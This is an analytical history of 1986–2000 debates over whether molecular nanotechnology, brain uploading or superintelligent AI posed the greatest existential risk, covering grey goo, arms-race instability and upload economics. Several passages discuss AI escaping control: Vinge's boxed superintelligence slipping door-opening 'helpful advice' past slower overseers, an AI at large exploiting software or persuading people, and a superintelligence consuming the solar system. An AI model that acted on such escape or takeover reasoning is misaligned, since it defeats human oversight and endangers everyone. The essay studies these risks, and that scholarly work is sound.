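# Comparing the dangers of nanotechnology, uploading and advanced AI

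## The three technologies and what comparing their dangers involves

Molecular nanotechnology would use programmable molecular machines to build objects atom by atom. Uploading means copying a particular human brain into a computer so that the mind runs there. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) means machine minds that match and then surpass people at thinking. From the 1980s a small group of writers expected all three to arrive and remake the world, and they argued about which one threatened it most. They also argued about what order the three should come in, because each looked likely to make the others easier to build or easier to survive. As of December 2026, only AI has come anywhere near what they expected; nobody has built the molecular machines or uploaded a person.

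### Molecular nanotechnology

The Foresight Institute, a Californian organisation devoted to nanotechnology, traces the idea to the physicist Richard Feynman, who asked in 1959 what would happen if people could arrange atoms one by one. Eric Drexler, an engineer who co-founded the institute, developed it in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. The central concept is the assembler, a hypothetical molecular machine that could build a wide range of structures, including copies of itself.

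*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reprints Drexler's description. A box supports a stubby robot arm about a hundred atoms long. Behind the box, a device reads a tape, a long molecule whose bumps work like the holes in punched paper tape. The pattern of bumps makes the arm move and change the tool at its tip. Conveyors bring in energy and small groups of atoms. The arm moves each group into place on the unfinished object, and a chemical reaction bonds it there.

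Drexler estimated that an assembler would place a million atoms per second, roughly the pace of a fast enzyme. That is far too slow for one assembler to make anything a person could hold, since a single gram of carbon would take it about 1.6 billion years. Self-copying removes this difficulty. Drexler calculated that a complete self-copying system, with several arms, a tape reader, chemical processors and a simple computer, would need under 150 million atoms, and he allowed a billion to be safe. At a million atoms per second, such a system copies itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. Because the copies also copy themselves, one replicator becomes 2^(t/1000) replicators after t seconds. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there are over 68 billion. If they are mostly carbon, they weigh only about a milligram in total, but after about eight more hours of doubling the total reaches a ton.

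Both the promise and the fear come from this growth, which lasts only as long as the raw material and energy do. Drexler's replicator floats in a bottle of chemicals, but the frightening version could survive outside one. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) described robots the size of bacteria that feed on dirt or other organic matter and could eat the biosphere, poison it, burn it or block out the sunlight. Grey goo is the accidental form of this disaster, in which self-copying machines escape and consume living matter. Most of the writers in this debate worried more about nanowar, which is war fought with weapons made by molecular nanotechnology. To defend against hostile replicators, Drexler proposed the active shield, a standing system of molecular machines that would find and destroy them, much as an immune system deals with germs.

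None of this applies to most of what is called nanotechnology today. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann divide nanotechnology into four levels. The lowest includes ordinary chemical synthesis, nanomaterials and the finest kinds of lithography, and the highest is high-volume manufacturing with atomic precision. They expect the more substantial risks only at the highest level.

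### Uploading

The technical name for uploading is whole brain emulation, and Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, break it into three steps:

1. **Scan.** A microscope images the brain finely enough to show the individual connections between nerve cells. Most of the experts at a 2007 workshop in Oxford thought that a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres would be needed.
2. **Model.** Software traces each cell through the images, finds the synapses (the junctions where cells signal to one another), identifies the cell types and estimates how strongly each part acts on the next.
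3. **Run.** A computer runs the resulting model, together with a simulated body and some surroundings for it to live in.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes an additional first stage in current practice. Researchers record the activity of the living brain, because a wiring diagram alone does not show how the cells behave. To map the brain after death, technicians fix it chemically and cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, which destroys it.

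The plan was attractive because it seems to require so little theory. Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesize that a brain could be copied without knowing how it produces intelligence, much as a scribe can copy a book in a language he cannot read. The work would require only a full inventory of the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part changes from one moment to the next.

The precise definition of "emulation" used here treats the brain as a system whose state x changes by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is the input from the senses, and whose behaviour is an output O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, for the same inputs and starting state. It emulates the first only if it also runs on the same rule f. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary,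 which could reproduce the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing. The difference also matters for safety, because a good reason to trust an upload of a decent person would have to include evidence that the person's values were preserved, and a convincing imitation of the person's manner is not evidence of that.

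### General AI, seed AI and superintelligence

A general AI can do the whole range of intellectual work that people do, whereas a chess program can only play chess. Peterson and colleagues reserve the term for a machine that exceeds people at every intellectual task, but they note that others use it for one that merely equals them, on the common assumption that equality would not last long. Superintelligence is a mind far more capable than the best humans in almost every field. The term applies however that level of ability is reached, so an upload could become a superintelligence if someone ran it faster and then improved its design.

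Seed AI, by contrast, is a method. In *Re: seed AI*, a November 1999 message to the Extropians mailing list, Eliezer Yudkowsky claimed to have invented the term and defined a seed AI as one that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. The entry *Seed AI* on the discussion site LessWrong adds that the program may begin with very little intelligence and reach the human level and beyond over many rounds of rewriting. Each improvement makes the program better at making the next one. The process resembles the assembler's, but 68 billion assemblers can each do only what the first one did, while every version of a successful seed AI can do more than the last. Whether the improvement keeps accelerating or stalls depends on how quickly further improvements get harder to find, which nobody in 1999 could measure.

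### Who made the comparison

Four overlapping groups did most of the arguing. The Foresight Institute's circle consisted largely of engineers and writers who expected molecular nanotechnology and wanted the world to prepare for it. Much of the early dispute took place on the Extropians mailing list, an email forum for enthusiasts of radical technology. The Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky helped to found in 2000, set out to create a seed AI that would reliably pursue what is good for people, which Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) calls a "Friendly" AI. At Oxford, Bostrom, Anders Sandberg and other philosophers turned the arguments into academic papers, working from 2005 at the university's Future of Humanity Institute.

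These people read and corrected one another's work. Bostrom presented an early version of *Existential Risks* at a Foresight gathering in Palo Alto in April 2001, and Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, both specialists in molecular machines, took part in the Oxford workshop on brain emulation six years later. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of people working independently.

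### What "most dangerous" can mean

The largest dangers in this debate are existential risks, which Bostrom defines as risks whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He measures risks in general by their scope (how many people they threaten), their intensity (how badly each person would suffer) and their probability. Comparing technologies requires more measures than these three.

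Two people could agree on the facts about all three technologies and still disagree about which is most dangerous, because one is thinking of terrorists and the other of machines with bad goals. In 2002 Bostrom put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology at the head of a rough list of likely causes of human extinction. But nanotechnology ranks last for the risk that a technology will turn on its makers for reasons of its own, because an assembler has no motives and only follows instructions. An uploaded person has motives, and a superintelligence might too.

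The probability of a catastrophe depends on the chance that anyone builds the technology and the chance that it causes a catastrophe if they do. For example, a hypothetical machine with a 10 per cent chance of being built and a 50 per cent chance of then causing a catastrophe carries a 5 per cent risk. So does a machine that is certain to be built and has a 5 per cent chance of causing one. It might be sensible to watch for signs that the first machine is feasible, but to start work on safeguards for the second now. These estimates also depend on what people know. Bostrom counts the first atomic explosion as an existential risk because some people at the time feared that it might ignite the atmosphere, although this was physically impossible. On that view, a new calculation can lower the risk that should guide decisions, even if the technology hasn't changed.

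The severity of the possible disasters is hard to compare, even among existential risks. Replicators that ate the biosphere would kill everyone. In Bostrom's main scenario for uploading, one upload improves itself far ahead of everybody else, perhaps stops others from uploading, and shapes the whole future to its own preferences. People might survive that. Bostrom's paper lists a badly programmed superintelligence as a possible cause of both extinction and a permanently stunted future. Anyone who ranks these outcomes has to decide how much worse extinction is than unending tyranny, which facts about engineering can't settle.

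The dangers also differ in where the harm starts. Engineers can take precautions against accidents, for instance by making replicators depend on a chemical that does not occur in the wild. A person who wants to cause harm can leave those precautions out, which is why Bostrom, like Peterson and colleagues, worries more about misuse of nanotechnology than about grey goo. A machine with aims of its own is a third kind of problem, because it can cause harm even if it is kept out of the wrong hands. Bostrom's example is a superintelligence that is given a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculator to solve it, killing the person who asked.

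These sources overlap. The calculator disaster begins with a programmer's mistake, so it is also an accident. Military rivalry can also reintroduce risks of accident that careful design had removed. Bostrom gives the example of nuclear energy, which engineers could in principle have confined to peaceful reactors. In practice, it led to arsenals on hair-trigger alert and a constant risk of accidental war.

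A good defence makes a technology less dangerous, but its timing matters as much as its strength. Bostrom thought a destructive replicator would be considerably easier to develop than an active shield, which implies a period in which the weapon exists and the shield does not. Monitoring would be difficult during that period. Satellites can spot much of the equipment for making nuclear weapons, as Peterson and colleagues observe, but a handful of people in a small laboratory could work on molecular weapons. For AI, they start with computer security, arguing that an AI at large would find weak points in existing software and invent attacks on them, so a world open to ordinary hacking cannot be safe from general AI. Secure software is at best a necessary condition for safety, because a superintelligence might still get its way by persuading people.

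These comparisons take the technologies one at a time, but the arrival of one changes the danger from the others. An order-of-arrival argument judges a technology by that effect. In 2002, Bostrom wanted superintelligence to arrive before nanotechnology, partly because a superintelligence might design an active shield quickly and so shorten the period without one. He thought molecular machines would do little to make a superintelligence safer, though they would make uploading much easier. This kind of argument can favor hurrying even a very dangerous technology. It is useful in practice only if people can influence the order, which Bostrom believed they could to some extent. He thought a ban on a technology with large commercial potential would probably fail, but that it should still be possible to slow the dangerous technologies and speed up the protective ones, a policy he named differential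 technological development.

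## 1986 to 1998: the first warnings about replicators, machine minds and copied people

### Two threats in one book

People feared self-copying machines long before anyone proposed to build them from molecules. Freitas and Merkle list writers from every decade since the 1910s who worried that such machines might get out of control or displace living things. Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) presented the danger as an engineering forecast, with specific parts, speeds and a copying time. It was the first work to discuss how to develop molecular replicators safely.

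In the chapter "Engines of Destruction," Drexler discusses replicators and thinking machines together, and his reasoning about both starts from the observation that living things fall far short of what physics allows. In a passage that Freitas and Merkle reprint, artificial plants with leaves "no more efficient than today's solar cells" crowd out real plants and cover the land with foliage that nothing can eat. Brains are vulnerable to competition because nerve signals are slow compared with electrical ones. Drexler thought a machine built along the lines of a brain could run about a million times faster, which would fit a century of thought into 53 minutes.

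He also expected each technology to speed up the other. Assemblers could build tiny, fast computers, and AI systems that understood engineering could design better assemblers. His argument depended only on what he called "technical AI", which solves design problems, and not on "social AI", which can pass for a person in conversation.

Careful engineering might prevent an accident with replicators, but it would not stop a government that wanted to use them. Drexler gave two reasons to expect that some would. First, molecular machines directed by AI could infiltrate, seize and run a country, which would make them more useful to a conqueror than nuclear bombs, which can only destroy. Second, even a brutal government has some interest in keeping its people alive because it needs them to grow food, work and fight, but a government with replicators and AI would not need them. *The Coming Technological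 Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) summed up Drexler's worry as the possibility that governments "would simply decide that they no longer need citizens".

This second argument applies to any technology that replaces human labour, so AI could create the danger without molecular machines. Such technology would remove one restraint on governments. Whether they would then abandon their people depends on what other restraints remain, such as elections, and whether those could survive once people had lost their economic importance.

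### What the doubling example leaves out

Drexler expected so little warning because replicators would multiply exponentially. In his example, replicators in a bottle of chemicals double in number every 1,000 seconds, so one becomes more than 68 billion in ten hours. If the doubling continued, the copies would outweigh the Earth after about 38 hours, but Drexler noted that the chemicals would run out long before then.

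The arithmetic assumes that every replicator always finds the material it needs. But a ton of replicators has to absorb another ton of suitable molecules in the next 17 minutes, and two more tons in the 17 minutes after that. A machine that used soil or leaves instead of prepared chemicals would need extra equipment to break them down, which would make it bigger and slower to copy. Crowding would also slow growth, because only the replicators near the edge of a solid mass can reach fresh material.

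Energy and heat set another limit. Suppose that building a kilogram of replicators takes roughly as much energy as a kilogram of sugar releases when burned, about 16 million joules. A ton of them doubling every 1,000 seconds would then need 16 megawatts, which a small power station could supply. Twenty doublings later, a million tons would need 16 terawatts, not far below humanity's total rate of energy use. Much of that energy would turn into heat, which the replicators would have to shed before it damaged them.

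Such limits do more to slow the disaster than to rule it out. A single replicator needs about 104 doublings to match the weight of all the carbon in living things. At one doubling a week, that would still take only two years, but people would have a chance to notice and respond, which they would not have in 29 hours. Freitas later worked out the physical limits in detail, and they became one reason to worry less about grey goo.

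### Limited assemblers and active shields

One of Drexler's precautions was to restrict most people to limited assemblers, which would make only certain products and could not be used to build replicators. *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, a chapter of the 1991 book *Unbounding the Future* by Drexler, Chris Peterson and Gayle Pergamit, develops the idea into a system of regulation that separates experimental devices from approved products. Once a device had passed inspection, special-purpose factories could produce it cheaply for everyone. Ordinary customers would then have little reason to break the safety rules, because they could already get what they wanted, but the scheme would do much less to stop somebody who wanted a weapon.

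Drexler proposed the active shield as a defence against people who would deliberately build dangerous replicators. He acknowledged that comparing it to an immune system makes the job sound easier than it is. Most machines only have to cope with nature and clumsy users, but a shield has to cope with anything an intelligent enemy could build. He proposed developing shields by running both sides of an arms race in the laboratory until the defence won reliably. He expected automated design systems to help, so the best protection against replicators depended partly on progress in AI.

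Drexler wanted democracies to develop the technology first and build the shields. He did not want a ban, because countries that obeyed it would lose the lead to countries that ignored it. *Policy and Prospects*, also from *Unbounding the Future*, describes a scenario in which the race for the lead goes badly. Japan is ahead, Europe watches with hostility, and the United States joins late but gains speed. Countries begin military programmes, some of them secret. Strategists play out nanotechnology wars and "come away shaken", because they keep finding strategies that favour whoever has the better technology.

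### Machine minds or amplified people

Drexler thought people could contain a superhuman AI by locking it up or building rules into it, then examine what it produced and use the results safely. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, disagreed in an essay he presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. The essay popularised the word "Singularity", which he used for the point at which minds greater than ours begin to drive progress and our existing ways of predicting the future stop working. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

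To show why locks would fail, Vinge asks the reader to imagine being shut in a house with a limited connection to masters who think a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner lasts about 32 seconds for the masters. Over several of those years, the prisoner could surely write "helpful advice" that would also happen to open the door. The argument assumes that the masters act on advice they cannot fully check. They could refuse, but then they would get nothing from the machine. The disagreement between Drexler and Vinge therefore depends on whether people can verify a plan that they could not have devised. They can often verify a mathematical proof, but a new drug or a large computer program is much harder because it may have effects that nobody thought to test for.

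Vinge objected to built-in rules on economic grounds. He thought that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it clearly less capable, so competition would favour machines without them. He doubted for the same reason that laws could stop the research. The military and commercial advantages were so great, he argued, that a country that banned it would only ensure that somebody else got there first. His objection would be much weaker if a safe machine could be just as useful as an unsafe one, but he saw no reason to expect that.

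Vinge put some hope in another route, which he called intelligence amplification. Engineers would extend human minds with better interfaces, networks and eventually implants, instead of building a new mind. His more modest ideas included admitting human-computer teams to chess tournaments and helping stroke patients with a brain link carrying only 100 bits a second. He also suggested wilder experiments that would give animal embryos access to simulated neural structures as their brains formed. He thought amplification was probably the easier way to reach superhuman intelligence, since evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a mind. It was also well under way, though most of its developers did not think of it in those terms.

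Vinge had hoped to show that amplification was clearly safer but admitted that he could not. One of his informal reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge argued that people have inherited the effects of millions of years of deadly competition, and that a machine designed from scratch "might possibly be a much more benign entity". But a machine without our inherited aggression might also lack our inherited sympathy, so his point counts against trusting amplified people and gives little reason to trust machines. In the end, he claimed only that amplification should be considered and might give people more options.

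Vinge also saw dangers other than extinction. He thought that in a world of superhuman minds, minds of about human ability would still be useful as components in larger systems, and that these might be the closest thing left to human beings. Some might be so obsessively devoted to a single task that a person like them would be put in a mental hospital today.

Vinge distinguished "weak" superhumanity, a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong" superhumanity, a mind of a different quality. He suggested that a dog's mind running at enormous speed would probably not reach any human insight even after a thousand years of dog life. The distinction creates a problem for comparing dangers, which Hal Finney described in Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), a mailing-list debate on Vinge's essay that included Yudkowsky. He wrote that if posthumans are to us as we are to insects, our attempts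 to analyse them look as hopeless as an insect's attempt to understand human society.

### From cheap copying to subsistence wages

Early uploads would be much easier to analyse, because they would be people, and economists know something about how people respond to wages, loans and competition. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) used standard economics to work out what would happen if uploads could copy themselves. After nine years in AI research, Robin Hanson thought human-level AI might be one of the hardest design problems there is. If so, computers might become powerful enough to run a brain well before anyone knew how to program a mind. Human work would still be valuable, and uploading would provide a new way to make workers.

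Hanson's example is an uploaded contract lawyer. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. The copy would have to find its own job and home, but it would start with all of her training. The lawyer does not care either way about having more people like herself around, so she agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living. That depends largely on whether its wages would cover its costs. The copy could even borrow the price of its brain and body and repay the loan from its earnings. Copying therefore makes sense to her as long as *w* > *c*, where *w* is the yearly wage for contract lawyers and *c* is the lowest yearly income a copy would accept, including its loan repayments.

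Suppose, using invented figures, that human lawyers earn $150,000 a year and that an uploaded one is content with $15,000. The first few thousand copies do very well, but each one adds to the supply of legal work and lowers the wage. Copying is still worthwhile at $50,000, and even at $20,000, so the lawyer stops only when the wage approaches $15,000. Even if most uploads dislike the idea, a few willing ones are enough, provided there are too many of them to conspire to keep wages up. By then the world has more contract lawyers than ever, a large fraction of them are copies of one woman, and many of the original lawyers have lost their jobs.

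The same thing would happen in professions where no upload is trained, because investors would lend a copy the money to learn the trade if the wage were high enough. Creative work might be affected later, since a thousand copies of one person would have less varied ideas than a thousand different people. Jobs that need an ordinary body might also be safer at first, so Hanson expected programmers to face competition before janitors.

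Wages would then fall further because *c* would also fall. The uploads who accept the least income would make the most copies, and the copies would share their attitudes far more reliably than children share their parents'. Lenders would speed this up by looking for capable people who will tolerate hard lives, since they are the most likely to repay. After many rounds of copying, most uploads would descend from the few originals with the most extreme values. Wages can keep falling until they reach subsistence, the point at which a copy living any more poorly would earn too little to afford even that poorer life. Hanson did not expect uploads to become as poor as possible, because selection would remove only the comforts that did not pay for themselves. An upload that worked better after a rest would still get one.

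An ordinary human cannot live on what a computer costs to run, so people who depended on their wages could lose their livelihood even though nobody had attacked them and the world was growing richer. Because Hanson expected total wealth to rise, he thought almost everyone could gain if they owned shares and property as well as their ability to work. If the value of future earnings fell by nine-tenths and shares grew tenfold, someone with 80 per cent of their wealth in future earnings and 20 per cent in shares would end up about twice as rich, while someone with no shares would lose 90 per cent of their wealth. Hanson advised people to diversify, and said that politicians who felt they had to act should tax uploads and compensate the losers instead of banning the technology. He conceded that political systems had often failed to find such bargains.

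The characteristic danger of uploading, as Hanson first described it, is poverty and marginalisation, which might come quickly. The uploads could suffer worse. Someone who stole one copy might secretly run millions of them and torture them into working. Copies that ran out of money would face eviction from the hardware they ran on, though Hanson expected selection to favour people who saw this as little more than forgetting a drunken party.

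Hanson was less worried about rebellion. He observed that short people could in theory rise up tonight and kill all the tall people, but they have tall friends, and they know that another group might be next. He concluded that uploads should live, work and trade among everyone else, and that treating them as property would be especially unwise. The comparison is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument, because short people have much the same values as tall people, whereas he predicted that uploads' values would change very quickly under selection and that many uploads would live much faster than their human neighbours. Integration might keep the peace at first but become difficult later. He eventually expanded the scenario into a book.

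### Why an armed peace might not last

Hanson saw "no clear military implications" in uploading beyond the general risks of rapid change. Soldiers with recent backups would not need to fear death, but he regarded this as the ordinary effect of cheap labour on armies. *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud 1997) gives a reason to take cheap labour more seriously. It argues that the supply of people limits military production more than materials or technology do. People also get tired, make mistakes and resist being sent into senseless wars, so anything that can replace them in factories and armies would let a country arm faster. Gubrud was writing about AI, but copied workers would remove some of the same limits.

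Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, prepared the paper for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology. He started from Drexler's assemblers and considered what would happen between countries that all had them. He gave little weight to exotic weapons. A germ that kills people with particular genes, for instance, would endanger its makers and be useless against an enemy whose war machine did not depend on people. He was concerned about how many weapons countries could make and how fast, and he analysed this danger with two ideas from Cold War strategy.

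An arms race is unstable if a country can gain a significant advantage by surging ahead. Self-copying factories would make almost any race unstable. If replicators double in number every *T* and one country starts building them a time *d* after its rival, the rival will have 2^(*d*/*T*) times as many. Gubrud thought that *T* might be as short as 15 minutes, so a country that started an hour late would be outnumbered 16 to 1. With ordinary factories, a country that started a month late on a two-year programme would have about 4 per cent less at the end. The exponential lead is also temporary, because the latecomer can catch up when both countries run short of matter and energy, perhaps within hours. The leader therefore has a reason to attack while its lead lasts, and the other country has a reason to prevent that lead in the first place.

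These figures depend heavily on *T*. Gubrud acknowledged that early systems would be slower and would need special facilities, such as vats of fluid. If each generation took a month, an hour's delay would hardly matter, and even a month's delay would leave a ratio of only two to one. The instability is worst if a rival can produce many generations before anyone notices and responds, so early detection is valuable even where it cannot prevent a build-up.

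Gubrud also warned of crisis instability, or first-strike instability, in which whoever moves first gains a significant advantage in the fighting. During the Cold War, submarines reduced the temptation to strike first, because neither side could be sure of destroying missiles it could not find. Gubrud expected that enormous numbers of tiny sensors would make anything as large as a submarine impossible to hide. The rival fleets would consist of vast numbers of small machines, mixed together throughout the oceans and in orbit near the Earth. One side could secretly order all its machines to attack their nearest enemies at the same moment. The other side's warning could travel no faster than light, and in practice would be slower.

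The build-up makes this worse. If the number of machines in a given volume of sea rises a thousandfold, the average distance between neighbours falls to a tenth, and the time needed to strike falls with it. Two countries that began arming only for fear of falling behind would each end up having to fear a strike within a fraction of a second. It is hard to see how an active shield could avoid this problem, because a government that found foreign machines throughout its territory might not believe they were there only to hunt for dangerous replicators. Gubrud warned that even infiltration by insect-sized spying devices would blur the line between peace and war.

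Gubrud did not expect nuclear weapons to guarantee peace. Assemblers could dig shelters for a whole population, perhaps within days, and swarms of small machines could disable missiles before launch. A country afraid of this might respond by building many more warheads, and with molecular manufacturing it could build millions. The result would be a new balance of terror, which might still be unstable. During the Cold War, leaders eventually accepted that nobody could win a nuclear war, but the Cuban missile crisis came 13 years after the first Soviet bomb, and Gubrud judged that a few accidents or bad decisions could have turned it into a catastrophe. Leaders would not have years to learn the same lesson in an arms race that ran its course in days.

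Gubrud wanted countries to agree on controls before any crisis began. A ban on every military use of assemblers might be impossible to verify, but he thought countries could verify a promise not to produce huge quantities of weapons if they allowed monitoring on their own territory. His most urgent proposal, apart from nuclear disarmament, was a treaty against weapons in orbit and attacks on objects in space. In the long run he saw no alternative to a shared international security system. Controls on massive arsenals address the danger from states much better than the danger from terrorists, because they would do little against a small group with a hidden laboratory.

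The paper also treats AI as an independent route to the same danger. It contains an early use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence", for systems that could do any industrial or military job that requires a human mind. If such systems ran every mine, factory and weapon, the whole economy could copy itself, though more slowly than an assembler could. AI might therefore lead to the kind of arms race Gubrud feared even if assemblers proved impossible.

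Gubrud thought the worst case would be for assemblers to arrive with or after advanced AI, because AI would shorten the time between the first assembler and its mass deployment. If assemblers came earlier, the world would have more time to come to terms with their implications. Three years before, Hanson had suggested in a footnote that a delay would instead probably make the arrival of assemblers less sudden, since ordinary manufacturing would have had time to narrow the gap. But he thought a delay to uploading would make the change more sudden, because computers would be cheaper and the first few uploads could copy themselves into almost every job at once. If advanced AI is likely to come soon, Gubrud's consideration is probably the stronger one, because systems that can design and run new industries could matter more to the speed of the change than how good the old factories were.

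## 1999 and 2000: the mailing-list dispute over which technology was worse

In March 1999, Yudkowsky told the Extropians mailing list that humanity had no more than a 30 per cent chance of survival, and probably less. He thought 2020 was the most realistic date for a seed AI to grow into a superintelligence, but he expected nanowar before 2015. His most optimistic guess was that the AI might be ready by 2006, though nanowar could come as early as 2003. With so little time, he did not think anyone could be choosy about what kind of superintelligence came first.

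A list member who signed as den Otter disagreed with him, arguing that superintelligence was the greater danger. Den Otter called nanotechnology fairly dumb technology in the hands of fairly dumb people, and said comparing it with superintelligence was like comparing "God vs monkeys with fancy toys". The two argued in long posts that summer, stopped, and started again in March 2000.

They agreed on more than their tone suggests. Yudkowsky's 2000 list of their common ground included the belief that nobody could force a sufficiently advanced mind to obey, even by writing its source code. They also agreed that such a mind's attitude to people was a coin-flip. They disagreed about whether to accept that risk in order to escape the other dangers.

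They also wanted different things. Den Otter cared most about personal survival and would have accepted almost any sacrifice to delay superintelligence until it was possible to become one. Yudkowsky wanted to create a mind that could discover what was right, and wrote that it was not his job to care whether humanity survived. But he claimed that hurrying AI was also the best choice for people who cared about humanity's survival, or only about their own. Readers can therefore judge that argument without sharing his priorities.

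### Why Yudkowsky expected a nanowar

Den Otter found recent history reassuring, because nuclear weapons had existed for more than fifty years without a nuclear war. Yudkowsky replied that this was largely due to the nature of the weapons. Only two countries had enough of them to damage the planet, so each could deter the other. Arsenals took years to build, so rivals could see them coming and keep the means to hit back with roughly equal force. Nuclear weapons also could not copy themselves. With mature nanotechnology, he thought, one person in a laboratory could build a complete arsenal from nothing in hours.

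Yudkowsky (1999), in *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)*, considered what might happen if Zyvex, a company trying to build assemblers, succeeded. Either the US government would confiscate the technology, or Zyvex would have to hide it until the company could fight the government and win. A government that had the technology might use it to conquer the world or try to keep it secret, and if the secret got out, another country might launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike. He expected the result to be a dictatorship or a nanowar.

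Yudkowsky (2000) was more certain that nanotechnology would end in disaster than of how that would happen. In *The Plan to Singularity*, a long strategy for building a seed AI before nanotechnology destroyed the world, he cited Gubrud's paper on international security as one of the arguments that had convinced him. But he admitted that he found the descent into chaos hard to picture, and that he could not find an account of the stages of nanotechnology's development or of how long the software for each would take. Those details matter here, as they did in Gubrud's arms race, because if the first assemblers are slow or hard to program, no lone inventor will be able to build an arsenal in hours, and the world will have some warning.

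### Forecast dates that leave one another out

Yudkowsky gave his forecasts as "CRNS" ("current rate, no Singularity") dates, his estimates of when each technology would arrive if work continued at its present pace and none of the other technologies arrived first. In July 1999, he put nanotechnology at 2015, superhuman AI at 2020, the first uploading at 2040 and uploading for ordinary people at 2060.

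Yudkowsky left the other technologies out of each estimate, even though assemblers could obviously build better brain scanners and faster computers, because he used the dates to find deadlines. If nanotechnology was going to destroy the world, he needed to know which projects could be finished first without its help. In the plan's estimates, AI was about ten years behind nanotechnology but easy to invest in and fairly easy to speed up, so he set a target of 2005 to 2010. Uploading was thirty years behind and much harder to speed up, so he thought it was basically impossible to finish it in time.

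The dates rested on thin evidence. For nanotechnology, the plan began with a 1995 magazine article that quoted Drexler as predicting 2015. Yudkowsky adjusted this to a 95 per cent chance of arrival between 2002 and 2020, with even odds by 2012, and then moved the halfway point to 2010 or earlier after reports of breakthroughs and large investments. (In the event AI came first, and nobody has yet built an assembler.)

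Yudkowsky's 2040 estimate for uploading, which did the most to rule out den Otter's plan, came from his memory of a paper by Ralph Merkle. When den Otter looked up the paper, it did not contain the estimate. Merkle had concluded that the technology of the next 10 to 20 years could determine the structure of a human brain for about a billion dollars. Yudkowsky conceded the point, though he still recalled seeing 2040 somewhere, and neither of them could find a source for it. He also objected that a wiring diagram is not an upload.

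Den Otter also pointed out an apparent contradiction. Yudkowsky expected almost everything Drexler had described to follow within a year of the first assembler, yet he expected uploading to take another 25 years. Yudkowsky answered that the 25-year gap came from comparing two dates that each ignored the other technology. If assemblers did arrive, the timeline would restart from that point, and he gave rough intervals for what would follow.

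| Development | Date if none of the others arrives first | Time after the first assembler |
|---|---|---|
| First assembler | 2015, later revised to about 2010 | – |
| Military goo (self-copying weapons) | – | 3 months |
| Spaceships | – | 6 months |
| Active shields against grey goo | – | 1 year |
| Working lunar colony | – | 2 years |
| Uploading | 2040 | 4 years |
| Uploading for ordinary people | 2060 | 6 years |
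| Superhuman AI | 2020 | not given |

If an assembler were built in 2015, these intervals would put uploading in 2019, a year earlier than den Otter had guessed and a year before the CRNS date for AI. But the AI date leaves out assemblers too, and the computers they could build would probably bring it forward, so uploading's one-year lead may not support den Otter. A more serious problem is that the weapons would arrive three years and nine months before uploading. The shields against grey goo would come nine months after the weapons, and Yudkowsky thought that no shield would ever stop military goo, so people might not survive long enough to upload.

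The same difficulty applied to AI. Den Otter pointed out that Yudkowsky's own dates put AI five years after nanotechnology, ample time to wipe out civilisation if nanotechnology was as dangerous as Yudkowsky believed. Yudkowsky agreed, and this was why he was trying to speed up AI.

### Conscience against room for error

On 1 August 1999, Yudkowsky wrote that AI and nanotechnology, considered as weapons, had equal destructive power, and that "the difference is that an AI can have a conscience". He saw little difference between vaporising the Earth and toasting it to charcoal. Four days later he compared this with the difference between being nuked and being shot: "Either way, you're dead." If the two technologies are equally lethal, AI is the lesser danger because only a mind can show mercy. He had written in March that a superintelligence might turn out to be benevolent, but that goo would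 not decide to spare you.

Den Otter thought AI was worse because it could make decisions. Den Otter argued that a person can run from nanotechnology, hide from it or even fight it, which leaves some room for error, but can do none of this against a superhuman mind. In a later post, den Otter described goo as stupid stuff that tries to take apart whatever it touches. If it spares other replicators, defenders could surround themselves with inactive machines that look like it, and molten rock or intense radiation might also keep it out. A superintelligence, however, would study each defence and invent a way past it.

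The claim that dead is dead compares only the severity of the worst outcomes. Someone choosing between two technologies also needs to know how likely each is to cause a disaster and how likely that disaster is to leave survivors. Suppose, using invented figures, that nanotechnology has an 80 per cent chance of leading to war and that half of such wars kill everybody, so the risk of extinction is 40 per cent. If a superintelligence has a 50 per cent chance of being hostile and a hostile one never leaves survivors, the risk from AI is higher, at 50 per cent, even though nanowar is more likely than a hostile superintelligence. If three-quarters of nanowars kill everybody, nanotechnology becomes the greater risk, at 60 per cent.

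Yudkowsky replied that he was worried about deliberately designed weapons, and that he doubted survivors would have much more defence against those than against a superintelligence. This is a fair reply to den Otter's decoys, which work only against an enemy that cannot learn. Human weapon designers can learn, but far more slowly than a superintelligence would. They also make mistakes, and some of them may want the war to end. The plan Yudkowsky published a few months later proposed refuges in space for survivors of a nanowar, which makes sense only if nanotechnology leaves at least a little of the room for error that den Otter saw in it.

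The argument from conscience is also incomplete, because assemblers would belong to people, and people have consciences. Yudkowsky's best support is the plan's rule that, in a large group of people, we should assume at least one will do what we fear. If fifty independent groups had assemblers and each had a 2 per cent chance of starting a war in a given year, the chance of at least one war that year would be 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 per cent. If a single superintelligence could restrain everyone else, safety would depend on only one conscience. That is an advantage, but only if one AI gets far enough ahead to restrain the rest.

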